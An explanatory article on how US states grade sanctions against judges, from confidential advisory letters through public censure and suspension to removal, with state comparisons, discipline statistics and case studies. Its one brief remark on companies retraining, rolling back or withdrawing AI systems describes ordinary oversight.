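# Graded sanctions in judicial discipline, from private admonition to removal, and graded remedies for AI systems

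## How judges are disciplined, and the steps available

Judicial discipline is how a US state responds when one of its judges breaks the code of judicial conduct, the written rules on how judges must behave in and out of court. Each state has a judicial conduct commission that investigates complaints against judges and either imposes a sanction or recommends one to the state's highest court. Sanctions range from a confidential letter advising the judge to take more care to removal from office. The steps between include formal private findings, public rebukes and, in most states, suspension without pay. Companies that run AI systems also have milder and harsher responses available when a system breaks a published rule for its behaviour. They can retrain it, restore an earlier version, restrict its use or withdraw it.

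States need a range of sanctions because judicial misconduct varies so much. Gray (2002) observes in *A Study of State Judicial Discipline Sanctions* that it runs from taking a bribe to accepting an award at a charity's fund-raising dinner. Through the 1960s, states that acted against a judge at all relied mainly on impeachment (trial by the legislature), address (removal by the governor at the legislature's request) and recall (a vote of the electorate), according to IAALS (2018), a legal-reform institute at the University of Denver. Each of these methods either removes the judge or imposes no sanction.

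California set up the first judicial conduct commission in 1960, according to the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Judges originally held five of its nine seats. Since a 1994 constitutional amendment, judges have held three seats and members of the public six. Most other states created their commissions between 1965 and 1980, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial conduct commission data now available using interactive tool* (2025). State supreme court justices are also subject to these systems, the Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse found in *Judicial Misconduct Procedures in All Fifty States and the District of Columbia* (2024). Federal judges are subject to a similar but separate process under an act of Congress.

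### From complaint to decision

A case usually starts with a complaint from someone involved in a lawsuit. Litigants and their relatives or friends filed 87 percent of the complaints that California's commission concluded in 2025, and lawyers filed 5 percent, according to figures in the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Active & Former Judges*. The commission first considers whether the alleged facts, if true and not otherwise explained, would amount to misconduct. Commissions generally dismiss more than 80 percent of complaints, by Gray's estimate, many because they allege a legal error, which is a matter for appeal.

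A complaint that passes this first reading leads to an investigation. According to the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Overview of Commission Proceedings*, this usually involves interviewing witnesses, reading court records and sometimes watching the judge in session. The commission then asks the judge to comment, unless the evidence has already shown that the complaint lacks merit. All of this is confidential, and the commission ordinarily will not even confirm that a complaint exists. In 2025 the commission put 28 matters on hold, 24 of them until the lawsuit behind the complaint was over.

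If the misconduct proves minor, the commission can close the case at this stage with a private response. Other cases proceed to formal charges. In Colorado, formal proceedings begin when the commission seeks public discipline or when a judge objects to private discipline. The Colorado Commission on Judicial Discipline describes these proceedings as "effectively a specialized kind of court case." In California, the charges and all later filings are open to the public. The commission or its appointees establish the facts at a hearing, which is public in 36 states by the National Center's count.

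Many cases end without a hearing because the judge accepts the outcome. The California Commission on Judicial Performance may publish an admonishment or a censure without a hearing if the judge consents. This helps to explain how it issued 63 of them between 2016 and 2025 while opening only 15 formal proceedings, based on the yearly figures in its *10-Year Summary of Commission Activity* (2026). A judge can also waive the hearing after being charged, as a Missouri judge named Thornhill did in October 2025, according to the Supreme Court of Missouri.

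If the judge contests the charges, most states require "clear and convincing" evidence. This standard is stricter than the ordinary civil test, preponderance of the evidence, under which the more likely version of events wins. It is less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal conviction requires. Some states accept a preponderance of the evidence instead.

According to Gray's survey, a reviewing court, usually the state supreme court, has the final say on the sanction in all states but one. In most states, the commission recommends a sanction and the court acts on it. Elsewhere, the commission's decision stands unless the judge asks for review. Until March 1995, California's Supreme Court censured and removed judges on the commission's recommendation. Since then, according to the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Case Statistics*, the commission has imposed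 every sanction itself, and the court chooses whether to hear a judge's petition.

Under either arrangement, the court normally reviews the sanction de novo, meaning that it makes its own judgment of the record instead of asking only whether the commission's choice was reasonable. It works from the commission's evidence and findings rather than holding a new trial. It checks that the evidence supports the findings, decides whether the conduct broke the code, and chooses a sanction. That sanction may be lighter or heavier than the commission's, so a judge who seeks review hoping for leniency can receive a harsher one. In the case of C. Randy Pool, a North Carolina district judge, the commission recommended censure for sexual misconduct. The state supreme court concluded that clear and convincing evidence supported the commission's findings and then ordered the censure, according to the summary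 in Justia's *Articles Posted in North Carolina Supreme Court*.

The weight a court gives the commission's opinion in a fresh review varies by state. Courts in Arizona and Texas have spoken of giving it "great deference". Utah's supreme court has said that it owes the commission no deference on the choice of sanction, and Oregon's takes a similar position but will use a well-reasoned recommendation as a point of reference. In Alabama, by contrast, a special tribunal called the Court of the Judiciary sets the sanction, and the supreme court cannot reduce it if the record proves the charges by clear and convincing evidence. These positions come from decisions that Gray collected in 2002, and some may have changed since.

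### What discipline is for

Courts say they discipline judges to preserve the integrity of the judicial system and public confidence in it and, when necessary, to protect the public from an unfit judge. They insist that the purpose is not to punish the judge, and Gray cites decisions to that effect from eight states, including California, Michigan and New York. More narrowly, they say a sanction should make the judge understand how serious the misconduct was, deter that judge and others, and reassure the public that the courts do not condone such behaviour.

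Judicial discipline and criminal punishment both aim to deter, and a judge who loses six months' pay may see little difference between them. But the stated purpose of protecting the public still affects decisions, because it leads a court to ask whether people can go on trusting the judge with their cases rather than what the judge deserves. It also gives a reason to pursue judges who have already left the bench. California's constitution allows the commission to continue a case after a judge retires or resigns, and to bar a former judge it censures from taking assignments in any state court.

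The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organization, publishes model rules for judicial discipline that states may adopt. In its commentary to *Rule 6. Grounds For Discipline; Sanctions Imposed; Deferred Discipline*, the ABA accepts that some misconduct is too minor for any discipline. It asks commissions to consider the seriousness of the breach, any pattern of improper conduct and the effect on others before deciding.

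### The steps in three systems

The ABA's Rule 6 is a template, so it helps to compare it with what states have enacted. California's commission has five measures. Washington's statute, *Disciplinary actions authorized* (Washington State Legislature, 2023), gives that state's commission three rebukes of increasing severity and reserves anything heavier for the state supreme court. The table runs from the lightest step to the heaviest, and a dash means that the list has no such step.

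| Step | ABA Model Rule 6 | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on treatment, education or other corrective action | Deferred discipline agreement between the judge and a panel of the commission | – | – |
| Confidential letter of advice or disapproval | – | Advisory letter | – |
| Confidential formal finding | Private admonition, by a panel of the commission with the judge's consent | Private admonishment | – |
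| Public rebuke | Public reprimand, by the highest court | Public admonishment, then public censure | Admonishment, then reprimand, then censure |
| Discipline as a lawyer | By the highest court | – | – |
| Limits on judicial duties | By the highest court | – | – |
| Suspension | By the highest court | – | By the supreme court, on the commission's recommendation |
| Removal | By the highest court | By the commission, after a hearing (or involuntary retirement, if the judge can no longer do the work) | By the supreme court, on the commission's recommendation |

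The three systems give their commissions very different powers. Under the ABA's rule, a commission cannot impose public sanctions on its own authority, although the ABA acknowledges that some states may prefer to allow it. California's commission can impose any of the sanctions, including removal, subject to review. Washington's commission can rebuke a judge but cannot remove one.

The same term can mean different things in different states. In California, an admonishment may be private or public, and a public one ranks just below censure, while in Washington reprimand falls between admonishment and censure. The Colorado Commission on Judicial Discipline can issue a reprimand or a censure in private, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It can also close a case with a "dismissal with concern", a confidential letter to educate the judge about a particular duty, or send the judge to a training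 or mentorship programme.

California's list also omits suspension, so a commission that finds censure too light has only removal left. By contrast, the National Center for State Courts counted 40 jurisdictions in 2025 that allow suspension without pay as a sanction. The disciplinary process can lead to removal in 44 states and the District of Columbia.

### How often commissions and courts use each step

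National counts cover only public outcomes because the private steps are confidential. California's commission publishes totals for both, without names, so its figures show much more of the range of discipline. The ten-year column below adds up its annual totals.

| Sanction | United States, 2001 | United States, 2023 | California, 2025 | California, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory letter | no count | no count | 12 | 173 |
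| Private admonition | no count | no count | 9 | 88 |
| Public rebuke | 73 | 75 | 13 | 63 |
| Suspension | 14 | 10 | not on the list | not on the list |
| Removal | 8 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

The 2001 column comes from Gray, who counted about 104 judges and former judges whom states publicly sanctioned that year. The 14 suspensions lasted from 15 days to a year. Six more judges resigned under agreements with commissions. About 47 of the cases were based on the judge's consent or on facts both sides accepted.

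The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial Conduct Reporter* (2024) lists approximately 121 public dispositions for 2023. They included 75 rebukes: 33 reprimands, 24 admonishments, 16 censures and two public warnings. Suspensions ran from seven days to a year. Fifteen judges agreed to resign or retire and never serve again, compared with six agreed resignations in Gray's year. Around 60 percent of all the cases ended by agreement. The two counts use slightly different categories, and two years are a poor basis for a trend, but in both counts most dispositions were public rebukes and removals were rare. The *Reporter* puts removals from 1980 through 2022 at about 470, or some eleven a year nationwide.

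Of the 328 sanctions that California's commission imposed from 2016 through 2025, 261, or about four in five, were advisory letters or private admonishments. Gray found a similar split for 2001, when the same commission imposed six public sanctions and 24 private ones. Arizona's commission conducted two formal proceedings that year and issued 42 informal sanctions. In these two states, a public rebuke was much less common than a confidential letter or finding, although the national totals alone would suggest that it is the normal result of proven misconduct.

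These numbers are all small compared with the number of complaints. California's commission concluded 1,786 cases in 2025. It closed 1,683 at the first reading and another 69 after inquiry. The remaining 34 ended in sanctions, among more than 1,800 judgeships. Complaints have risen by 44 percent since 2016, from 1,234 a year to 1,778, but sanctions fell from 45 to 34. The commission closed most of the additional complaints at the first reading. The totals do not show whether this is because complaints became weaker or screening became stricter.

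According to California's ten-year summary, the commission removed four judges between 2016 and 2025. It closed 22 other cases because the judge had retired or resigned with proceedings pending, and these closures are not listed as sanctions.

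## Cautions, admonitions, reprimands and censures

Most discipline consists only of a statement. The judge keeps the office, salary and caseload but receives a document that describes and disapproves of the conduct. Statements differ in how strongly they condemn the conduct and in who may read them. The mildest are confidential letters, some of which do not count as discipline, and the most severe is usually a published censure.

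### Private letters and findings

California's lightest sanction is the advisory letter, in which the Commission on Judicial Performance advises caution or expresses disapproval. According to its *Private Discipline*, the commission uses the letter mainly for improper conduct that was isolated or relatively minor. It may also send one for more serious conduct if the judge has understood the problem and taken steps to improve, or if strong mitigating factors offset the misconduct. The commission finds the letter especially useful when a judge has created an appearance of impropriety. In a 1999 case, the California Supreme Court described the letters' tone as ranging "from a mild suggestion to a severe rebuke".

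For more serious misconduct, the commission can issue a private admonishment, a notice that describes what the judge did and states the commission's conclusions. According to the California Commission on Judicial Performance, a judge may petition the state supreme court to review an admonishment but must seek a writ of mandate (a court order directing an official body to do its legal duty) to challenge an advisory letter.

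Both documents are confidential, and the person who complained learns only that the commission has taken appropriate corrective action. But the governor of any state, the US president and California's Commission on Judicial Appointments can obtain the full text when they are considering the judge for a judicial post. The commission may also consider past private discipline in a later case, particularly if the judge has repeated the conduct. Its annual reports summarize each case without naming the judge, omitting or obscuring details to protect confidentiality.

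Georgia limits later use of private admonitions more tightly. Under the Georgia Judicial Qualifications Commission's *Grounds for Discipline; Sanctions; Felony Indictment or Conviction* (2018), an admonition can serve as evidence in a later case against the judge only in deciding the sanction. The commission's investigative panel can issue one only with the judge's consent, before it files formal charges, and for minor misconduct that did little or no injury to the public, the legal system or the profession.

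Suppose a judge accepts a private admonition for shouting at a lawyer, and a year later another lawyer makes the same complaint. The commission must rely on evidence about the second incident and cannot use the admonition to infer that the judge shouted again. If it finds that the judge did, it can impose a heavier sanction because of the admonition. Judges are probably more willing to accept an admonition because it cannot be used to prove a later charge.

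Michigan's commission can send a judge two kinds of letter that are milder than an admonishment. According to the Michigan Auditor General (2026), it sends a letter of explanation when it finds no misconduct but would prefer that the judge not repeat the conduct, and a cautionary letter when the conduct was improper or questionable but relatively minor. For more troublesome conduct it issues an admonishment, which is also confidential. It can also recommend a more severe measure, private censure by the state supreme court, under the Michigan Court Rules' *Conclusion of Investigation; Notice*. The commission must give the judge written notice of the allegations and a reasonable chance to respond before it takes any of these measures.

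Michigan does not class either letter as discipline. Its commission uses the cautionary letter to advise caution or express disapproval. California's commission describes its advisory letter the same way, but California lists that letter as a sanction. Judges in the two states could therefore receive similar letters for similar lapses, but only the California judge would have a disciplinary record. This makes discipline totals from different states hard to compare.

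Colorado's private reprimand and private censure differ in the gravity of the breach. According to the Colorado Commission on Judicial Discipline, a private reprimand is for conduct that falls below the minimum standards for judges. A private censure is for a greater breach that still does not warrant public discipline. The commission issued one private reprimand and two private censures in 2025:

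- The reprimanded judge screamed at a litigant who had no lawyer and threatened to grant summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to the other side, although nobody had asked for it.
- One censured judge repeatedly questioned a defendant in a minor criminal case without allowing any answer, then ordered an evaluation in custody of the defendant's mental competency. The defendant's behaviour in court did not justify the order.
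- The other censured judge jumped to a factual conclusion and based a ruling on it, although the defendant and the defence lawyer tried to show that it was wrong.

All three judges treated people in court badly. Both censured judges also made a decision without a proper basis, whereas the reprimanded judge only threatened to. The three cases fit this distinction, though the commission does not explain its choices in these terms.

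### Measures that avoid a formal sanction

Colorado's commission typically chooses a "dismissal with concern" when it thinks discipline is unnecessary or inappropriate but expects personal advice to help the judge. The accompanying letter often includes suggestions, such as educational materials or tips on managing a caseload. The commission issued three of these dismissals in 2025 and dismissed 18 other matters without discipline.

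Diversion requires more of the judge, who agrees to a plan of remedial work for a set period. Besides training or mentorship, the plan may include counselling, treatment for alcohol or drug use, or regular reports on how promptly the judge is deciding cases. If the judge completes the plan, the commission dismisses the matter without discipline. The commission began two plans in 2025, and a judge completed another begun in 2024.

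The emphasis on mentorship reflects the complaints that Colorado receives. Anne Mangiardi, the commission's executive director, told state lawmakers that its biggest concern was delayed rulings, often by overworked judges who had let a case slip. She added that rural judges lack the built-in mentorship of working among colleagues, according to Colorado Politics' *Judicial discipline commission reports increased transparency, increased submissions* (2026). A public rebuke would do little to help a judge whose main difficulty is a lack of colleagues to consult.

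Georgia's equivalent is the deferred discipline agreement, which is also on the ABA's list. It is confidential and available only before formal charges, and only for misconduct that treatment, education or rehabilitation can address. Unlike Colorado, Georgia lists it among its sanctions, below the private admonition. Michigan reaches a similar result by dismissing a complaint on conditions, which may include a period of monitoring.

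These measures rank below a reprimand because they involve less condemnation, although they can demand more effort from the judge. A diversion plan, for example, may take months.

### Michigan's private cases in 2025

Michigan's commission reported 14 private outcomes for 2025: five letters of explanation, seven cautions and two admonishments. They went to 13 judges and one referee (a court officer who hears some matters for a judge), according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Michigan judicial misconduct report details private discipline in 2025* (2026). The commission closed 556 grievances that year, finding that 540 did not allege misconduct, had no basis, could not be proved, or concerned conduct the judge had adequately explained.

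One caution concerned a judge's power to jail someone for contempt of court, in this case for disrupting proceedings. Each time a defendant cursed in the courtroom, the judge added 93 days in jail, for a total of 558 days. The judge later reduced this to a single term of 93 days. The commission stated that a judge may not impose more than 93 days for contempt or make such terms run one after another. Afterwards the judge studied the law on contempt and shared the lessons with local lawyers.

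The published account gives no reasons for choosing a caution, which may seem mild for an error that could have kept someone in jail for more than a year beyond the legal limit. But the judge had reduced the sentence and made an effort to learn, and in those circumstances California's commission would also consider an advisory letter for a more serious lapse.

The newspaper identified the judge by matching the summary with earlier press coverage, and noted that the Michigan Supreme Court had once suspended the same judge for nine months over unrelated misconduct. If the identification is right, a judge with a serious disciplinary record still received a confidential outcome that Michigan does not count as discipline.

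The two admonishments were for a series of problems. One of the judges failed to report properly that someone no longer owed child support, which led to an improper warrant for that person's arrest. This judge also delayed hearings and decisions, signed orders that conflicted with each other, and signed others that had no effect. The commission also found that a court administrator had been treated so poorly that it contributed to the administrator's resignation, and that campaign rules had been broken, but its findings do not show which judge was responsible for which conduct. Even a private admonishment can come with an obligation. The commission ordered a judge who had made derogatory comments to an employee and been disrespectful towards court staff to complete training within 60 days.

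Among the cautions and explanations were these:

- A judge presided over a case in which the same judge had earlier been the defence lawyer.
- A judge whose adult daughter was the victim in a criminal case wrote to the judge handling it, hoping to influence the defendant's bond, and did not send the letter to the lawyers.
- A judge held a lawyer in contempt and had the lawyer removed, which left the defendant without counsel when the time came to speak before sentencing.

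Nearly half of the 14 had taken too long over their work. One took almost four years to decide a case after a trial without a jury.

### Public statements

A public sanction names the judge. In California, a public admonishment and a public censure have the same form, a notice describing the conduct and the findings. The commission gives the notice to the judge, the complainant, the press and the public. It generally chooses between the two sanctions based on the nature and impact of the misconduct.

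Washington distinguishes more clearly between its lightest public measure, the admonishment, and its heaviest, the censure. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Definitions*, an admonishment is advisory. The commission cautions the judge not to engage in certain behaviour and may require corrective action. A censure requires the judge to appear in person before the commission, which must find that the conduct harmed the integrity of the judiciary and undermined public confidence in the administration of justice.

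Under the Washington Commission on Judicial Conduct's *Discipline*, the commission issues all discipline in open session, so even an admonishment is public. Under the same rule, a vote for one sanction counts as a vote for every lighter one, so the sanctions need a fixed order of severity. If four members want a censure and three want a reprimand, all seven have in effect supported a reprimand.

In Washington, a judge can be admonished for a single conversation. Jeffrey Goodwin, a district court judge, believed that two court administrators had leaked information about a human resources complaint against him. He accepted that he had spoken to them impatiently and discourteously in a private meeting in January 2014, according to HeraldNet's *Judge draws scrutiny from state conduct commission*. He agreed to read the code of judicial conduct, not to repeat the behaviour, and not to retaliate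 against anyone who had cooperated with the commission.

Other states use the same words for different steps. The table lists measures that consist of a statement, ordered from lighter to heavier within each cell. A dash means the state's list has no such step.

| State | Letter sent with a dismissal | Private sanction | Public sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Advisory letter or warning | – | Reprimand, censure |
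| California | – | Advisory letter, admonishment | Admonishment, censure |
| Colorado | Dismissal with concern | Reprimand, censure | Reprimand, censure |
| Georgia | – | Admonition | Reprimand, censure |
| Michigan | Letter of explanation, letter of caution | Admonishment, censure | Censure |
| Washington | – | – | Admonishment, reprimand, censure |
| Wisconsin | Letter of concern or warning | Reprimand | Reprimand, censure |

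Admonishments are always private in Michigan and always public in Washington. A reprimand is the lowest sanction in Wisconsin's constitution. Censure is consistently the most severe of these statements. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct classes a public reprimand as an "informal sanction", so "informal" there does not mean confidential.

Similar conduct can also lead to a public sanction in one state and a private one in another. *Dangerous dog case results in admonition of municipal judge* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the Texas commission publicly admonished a judge who had held a lawyer in contempt during a hearing about a dangerous dog. The Michigan judge who held a lawyer in contempt and removed the lawyer from court received a confidential letter. The facts of the two cases may differ in ways that explain this.

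### Why Wisconsin reprimanded Judge Ziegler

Annette Ziegler, a Wisconsin trial judge, won election to the state supreme court in April 2007. Between 2001 and 2006 she had handled 11 cases involving the West Bend Savings Bank while her husband was one of its paid directors. Wisconsin's code requires a judge in that position to step aside unless the parties waive the conflict. In 2008 the court she had joined publicly reprimanded her and explained its choice of sanction at length in *In re Judicial Disciplinary Proceedings Against the Honorable Annette K. Ziegler*.

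The violation was "willful" in the statutory sense, because she knew of her husband's position and should have known the rule. But the court accepted that it was inadvertent, since she had heard the bank's cases before her husband joined its board and had continued to do so. Neither she nor her family gained anything. No party to the 11 cases complained or tried to reopen one, and a panel of appeal judges found that any other judge would have decided them the same way. She had disclosed the directorship in her annual financial statements, and she cooperated with the investigation and apologized.

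Against this, the conduct had continued for five years and might have lowered public respect for the courts. The court also treated her conduct in several other cases, where she or her husband had owned substantial stock in one of the parties, as an aggravating factor. It did so even though the commission had already dismissed those allegations with a warning letter.

The court decided that a private reprimand could not convey to the public how seriously it viewed the breach of such a clear rule. It rejected suspension because every earlier Wisconsin judge who had received more than a reprimand had shown some moral culpability, which it did not find in Ziegler's case. The panel had compared Ziegler with two other judges, Dreyfus and Crivello. Dreyfus had served a 15-day suspension for falsely certifying that he was up to date with his cases and then lying about it. Crivello had received a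 public reprimand for battering his wife. The panel considered Ziegler's conduct much less serious than Dreyfus's and saw no reason to go beyond Crivello's sanction.

The court also cited the case of Laatsch, a municipal judge reprimanded for hearing cases against his own niece and nephew. His conduct was the closest match, but his case is weak support for leniency because, as the court acknowledged, he had already lost his seat and a public reprimand was the only realistic sanction.

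Wisconsin's constitution places censure between reprimand and suspension, but the court did not consider it. The court had never censured a judge or defined the term, and neither Ziegler nor the commission had raised it. In practice the court was choosing between reprimand and suspension, and it may have found suspension too harsh partly because no sanction in between was in use. One justice dissented because the court relied on lawyers' assertions instead of evidence, but did not object to the reprimand itself.

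### Why Alaska censured Judge Dooley

Timothy Dooley was a superior court judge in Nome, Alaska. Between May 2013 and August 2014 he made five remarks in court that he later admitted had broken the code of judicial conduct. While sentencing a man for sexually abusing a 14-year-old girl, he said that some girls seem to be "temptresses". During a domestic violence trial he apologized to jurors for not being able to slap the victim around to make her speak louder. He also warned litigants without lawyers that people who break their oaths go to hell.

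The Alaska Supreme Court's *In the Disciplinary Matter Involving Honorable Timothy D. Dooley* (2016) follows a method that the ABA designed for disciplining lawyers. The court considers which duty the judge violated, the judge's state of mind and the harm done or risked. These factors determine a presumptive sanction, which the court then adjusts, if necessary, for aggravating and mitigating factors and past cases.

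Dooley had broken his duties to be courteous and to avoid the appearance of bias. His state of mind was negligent, since the commission found that he was not actually biased, although others reasonably thought he was. No injury to a particular person was proved, but his remarks had damaged the public's view of the courts. These findings led the court to censure him rather than suspend him. The court weighed his pattern of remarks from the bench against his being new to the job and his cooperation with the commission, and decided that these factors did not warrant a different sanction.

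It did, however, discount Dooley's remorse. He had expressed none until the week before his hearing, and his lawyer had argued that the court system was largely to blame for giving too little help to the only judge in a small town. Colorado's commission treats isolation as a reason to offer mentors, but Alaska's court would not accept it as an excuse because Dooley had known what the post involved when he applied.

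The commission had also recommended a mentor for a year and training on subjects such as domestic violence and cultural awareness. The court did not rule on either. Dooley had declined to stand in his retention election, in which voters decide whether a judge stays, and would leave office in February 2017. The measures most likely to change his behaviour therefore no longer had a purpose, which left only the censure.

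### England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales face three sanctions short of removal, all of them statements. They are, in ascending order, formal advice, formal warning and reprimand. The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, issues them with the agreement of the Lord Chancellor, a government minister. The Judicial Conduct Investigations Office, which handles complaints, says that senior judges can deal informally with acts that fall short of misconduct. Any finding of misconduct must include a recommended sanction. Michigan's cautionary letter, for conduct that was improper but does not warrant discipline, has no obvious place in that scheme.

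The Judicial Conduct Investigations Office sorts cases into misconduct, serious misconduct and gross misconduct to link behaviour to sanction, according to its *JCIO Annual Report 2024-2025*. Individual decisions still depend on the circumstances. Solicitor News reported that a magistrate named Letherby received formal advice for shouting at a member of court staff. He was under considerable personal stress, had not planned the outburst, and had an unblemished record of 22 years. Solicitor News also reported that a magistrate named Williams received a formal warning despite a clean record of 29 years. Her conduct was repeated, and her experience as a presiding justice counted against her.

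Consistency can also be a reason to reduce a sanction. An investigating judge recommended a formal warning for a circuit judge who had been overfamiliar with a junior member of staff, but the Lady Chief Justice reduced it to formal advice as the more consistent sanction, according to Legal Futures' *Circuit judge was "overfamiliar" with junior female staff member*.

The office publishes a statement when it finds misconduct and removes most statements after two to six years, leaving those about more severe sanctions up longer, according to the encyclopedia article *Judicial Conduct Investigations Office*.

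An English reprimand is the last step before removal, as a public censure is in California. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Discipline consultation response* (2022) included a proposal for suspension in cases that fall just short of removal. Most of the other reforms took effect in October 2023, but the office still lists no sanction between reprimand and removal.

### Whether a statement is really a sanction

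The obvious objection to all of these measures is that they have no tangible consequences for the judge, who returns to the same courtroom on the same salary. Some judges even ask for such a measure as the lenient outcome. One Michigan judge, accused of bullying staff and delaying the release of a court-ordered psychological report, argued in July 2026 that any discipline should go no further than public censure, as Dorsey reports in *Judge Disputes Misconduct, Says Only Censure Warranted* (2026).

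If discipline is meant to protect the public rather than punish the judge, a sanction should not be measured by how much it hurts the judge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this view in Ziegler's case when it concluded that a suspension would not restore public trust any better than a reprimand. The argument is weaker for deterrence, which courts also give as an aim, because a statement of disapproval does little to deter a judge who cares little about reputation.

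Commissions also defend private admonishments as warnings. California and Michigan both say they are meant partly to correct problems early, in the hope that judges will not repeat them or do worse. Neither the California commission nor Michigan's auditor cites any study of how often privately disciplined judges offend again. Such a study would be hard to interpret, because commissions send letters to the judges whose lapses were mildest and who showed the most understanding, and many of those judges might have improved without one.

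The better-supported reply is that a statement creates a record, which can make the next sanction heavier. In England, a formal warning to a Ms Buckingham rested partly on her previous conduct, according to the Judicial Conduct Investigations Office. Georgia's rule on private admonitions is also meant to create such a record. The statement may do the judge little harm at first, and the record matters only if the judge offends again and someone reports it.

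In states where judges face election, public statements can also inform voters, but the timing often limits their value. The allegations against Ziegler became public in March 2007, during her campaign, and she won the following month. The reprimand came a year later, after she had begun a ten-year term. Private discipline does not reach voters. In California, a governor considering a judge for promotion can read the judge's advisory letters, but the voters who decide whether to keep that judge cannot.

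Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether commissions choose the right response. A review in Michigan may soon provide a partial check. In response to concern about racial disparities in its public cases, the state's commission has hired the National Center for State Courts to review its work, with results due by the end of 2026. According to the Michigan Auditor General, the Center will examine, among other things, whether the severity of outcomes is related to the severity of the allegations.

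## Suspension, fines and limits on a judge's duties

A judge who receives a public censure goes back to work on full pay. A suspended judge keeps the office but may not hear cases for a set time, usually without pay. Courts and commissions can also take smaller measures, such as fining a judge, withholding some or all new cases, or requiring training, treatment or a mentor.

### Suspension as a sanction and interim suspension

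A court imposes suspension as a sanction after it finds misconduct. An interim suspension keeps a judge off the bench while a criminal or disciplinary case is pending, before anyone has proved the charge.

California does not list suspension as a sanction but does use interim suspension. Under article VI, section 18 of the state constitution, a judge who faces a felony charge, or who has asked the state supreme court to review an order of removal, may not sit but is still paid. The commission may bar a judge from sitting once it opens formal proceedings. A judge convicted of a felony is suspended without pay but recovers the lost pay if a higher court reverses the conviction.

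An interim suspension protects litigants from a judge who may be unfit. Because the judge may have done nothing wrong, there is good reason to keep paying their salary. That reason no longer applies once a court has found misconduct, but stopping the salary does not protect litigants any further. Unpaid suspension must therefore be justified by the other aims of discipline, which are deterrence and showing the public that the courts take the misconduct seriously.

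### Fines, limits on cases and conditions

Fines are rare and small. Gray found that three public rebukes in 2001 came with fines, of $100, $756 and $1,500, and that one removal that year also included a monetary sanction. Neither the ABA's model rule nor the California and Washington lists include fines. Even a short unpaid suspension can cost a judge more, since five working days' pay on a $150,000 salary is about $2,900.

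Limits on duties leave the judge in office with less or different work. They are most useful when a problem is temporary or affects only part of the job. The Judicial Conduct and Disability Committee's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2026) recounts two examples from a Senate report on a forerunner of the federal discipline law. In one, a judge takes no new cases while undergoing treatment for alcoholism. In the other, a judge with an excessive backlog takes no new cases until it shrinks.

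Most states also let commissions or courts attach conditions to a sanction, such as further education or mentoring. These conditions accompany a sanction, whereas Colorado's diversion plans replace one. According to Gray, a single censure may include a suspension or a fine, along with conditions. Combining them makes sense because a censure or suspension doesn't correct a problem such as a bad temper or poor case management, and required training alone does little to show the public that the conduct was wrong.

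### How courts set the length

Courts have little precedent of their own for setting the length of a suspension, because most states, as Gray noted in 2002, have at most one or two formal cases a year. They often look to other states, as the Washington Supreme Court did in the case of Judith Eiler, a King County district court judge.

Eiler handled mainly traffic and small claims cases, in which most people had no lawyer. In February 2005 she accepted a reprimand for treating litigants rudely in nine cases. The reprimand required her to take ethics training, attend behavioural therapy, study the code of judicial conduct and avoid similar misconduct. She completed these requirements in August 2006, but complaints continued. The commission charged her with misconduct in 15 more cases, in which she had interrupted people, sometimes whistled at them to get their attention, and told traffic defendants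 that they drove like idiots. In 2009 it censured her and recommended 90 days' suspension without pay, although its disciplinary counsel had wanted her removed.

The court suspended Judge Eiler for five days. Justice Johnson (2010), in *In re the Disciplinary Proceeding Against Eiler*, wrote the lead opinion for four of the nine justices. He agreed that she had broken the rule requiring judges to be patient, dignified and courteous, but rejected the commission's findings that she had undermined the integrity of the courts and denied people their right to be heard. He noted that she had ended most hearings by asking whether the litigants had anything else to say.

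Johnson then compared her with judges in other states. Most of those who had behaved similarly received a reprimand or censure. He considered the judges whom courts had suspended for long periods to be generally worse offenders, among them these:

| Judge | State and year | Conduct | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliston | Missouri, 1990 | Discourteous and abusive to lawyers | 15 days, unpaid |
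| Sassone | Louisiana, 2007 | Extremely sarcastic, rude and impatient to a lawyer | 60 days, unpaid |
| Moore | Michigan, 2001 | Discourteous, unduly severe and interrupted litigants | Six months, unpaid |
| O'Neill | Ohio, 2004 | Discourteous, swore in court, coerced parties to speed up cases and misrepresented the truth | Two years |
| Krake | Louisiana, 2006 | Among other things, presided while visibly drunk | Rest of the term |

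Based on the comparisons alone, Eiler would have received another reprimand or a censure. Johnson went further because the first reprimand had not worked. Eiler had also defended her manner as part of her judging style, and testified that she had accepted the 2005 findings only to end that investigation. Johnson warned that the court might remove her if she did not improve. He did not explain why he chose five days rather than another short period.

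Four justices dissented and would have imposed the full 90 days. Justice Alexander, writing for them, argued that a second sanction for the same behaviour should be considerably heavier than the first, and that five days was only a slight increase. Justice Sanders saw no sense in a much harsher sanction for a lesser violation, since the 2005 reprimand had covered breaches of five rules and the new case involved one. He would have reprimanded her again, but joined the four who favoured five days to avoid 90.

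In the three opinions, Sanders considered the new misconduct by itself, Alexander considered the increase from the last sanction, and Johnson tried to account for both the increase and comparable cases. None cited evidence that 90 days off the bench would change a judge's behaviour more than five days would.

### Stacking sanctions when a court cannot remove a judge

Washington's court could have removed Eiler if she had reoffended, but when Gray wrote in 2002, five states (Maine, Massachusetts, Tennessee, Vermont and West Virginia) did not allow removal through judicial discipline. In those states, only impeachment or address could remove a judge.

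West Virginia's disciplinary rules also cap the lesser sanctions, at one year for an unpaid suspension and $5,000 for a fine. In *In the Matter of Toler* (2005), the state's Supreme Court of Appeals held that it may impose a sanction for each separate violation of the code and impose them consecutively, so the caps apply to each violation rather than to the whole case. A judge who committed four separate violations could in principle face four years without pay and $20,000 in fines.

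Stacking lets the court respond to serious misconduct, but it makes the total depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Ten insults in one afternoon could be one violation or ten. Stacking also blurs the line between suspension and removal. A West Virginia magistrate serves a four-year term, so four consecutive one-year suspensions could last the whole term. Gray groups suspensions until the end of a term with agreed resignations, as ways states keep an unfit judge off the bench, rather than with ordinary suspensions. However, a judge who has only been suspended may be free to run again, while removal often bars a return.

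### What a federal judicial council may order

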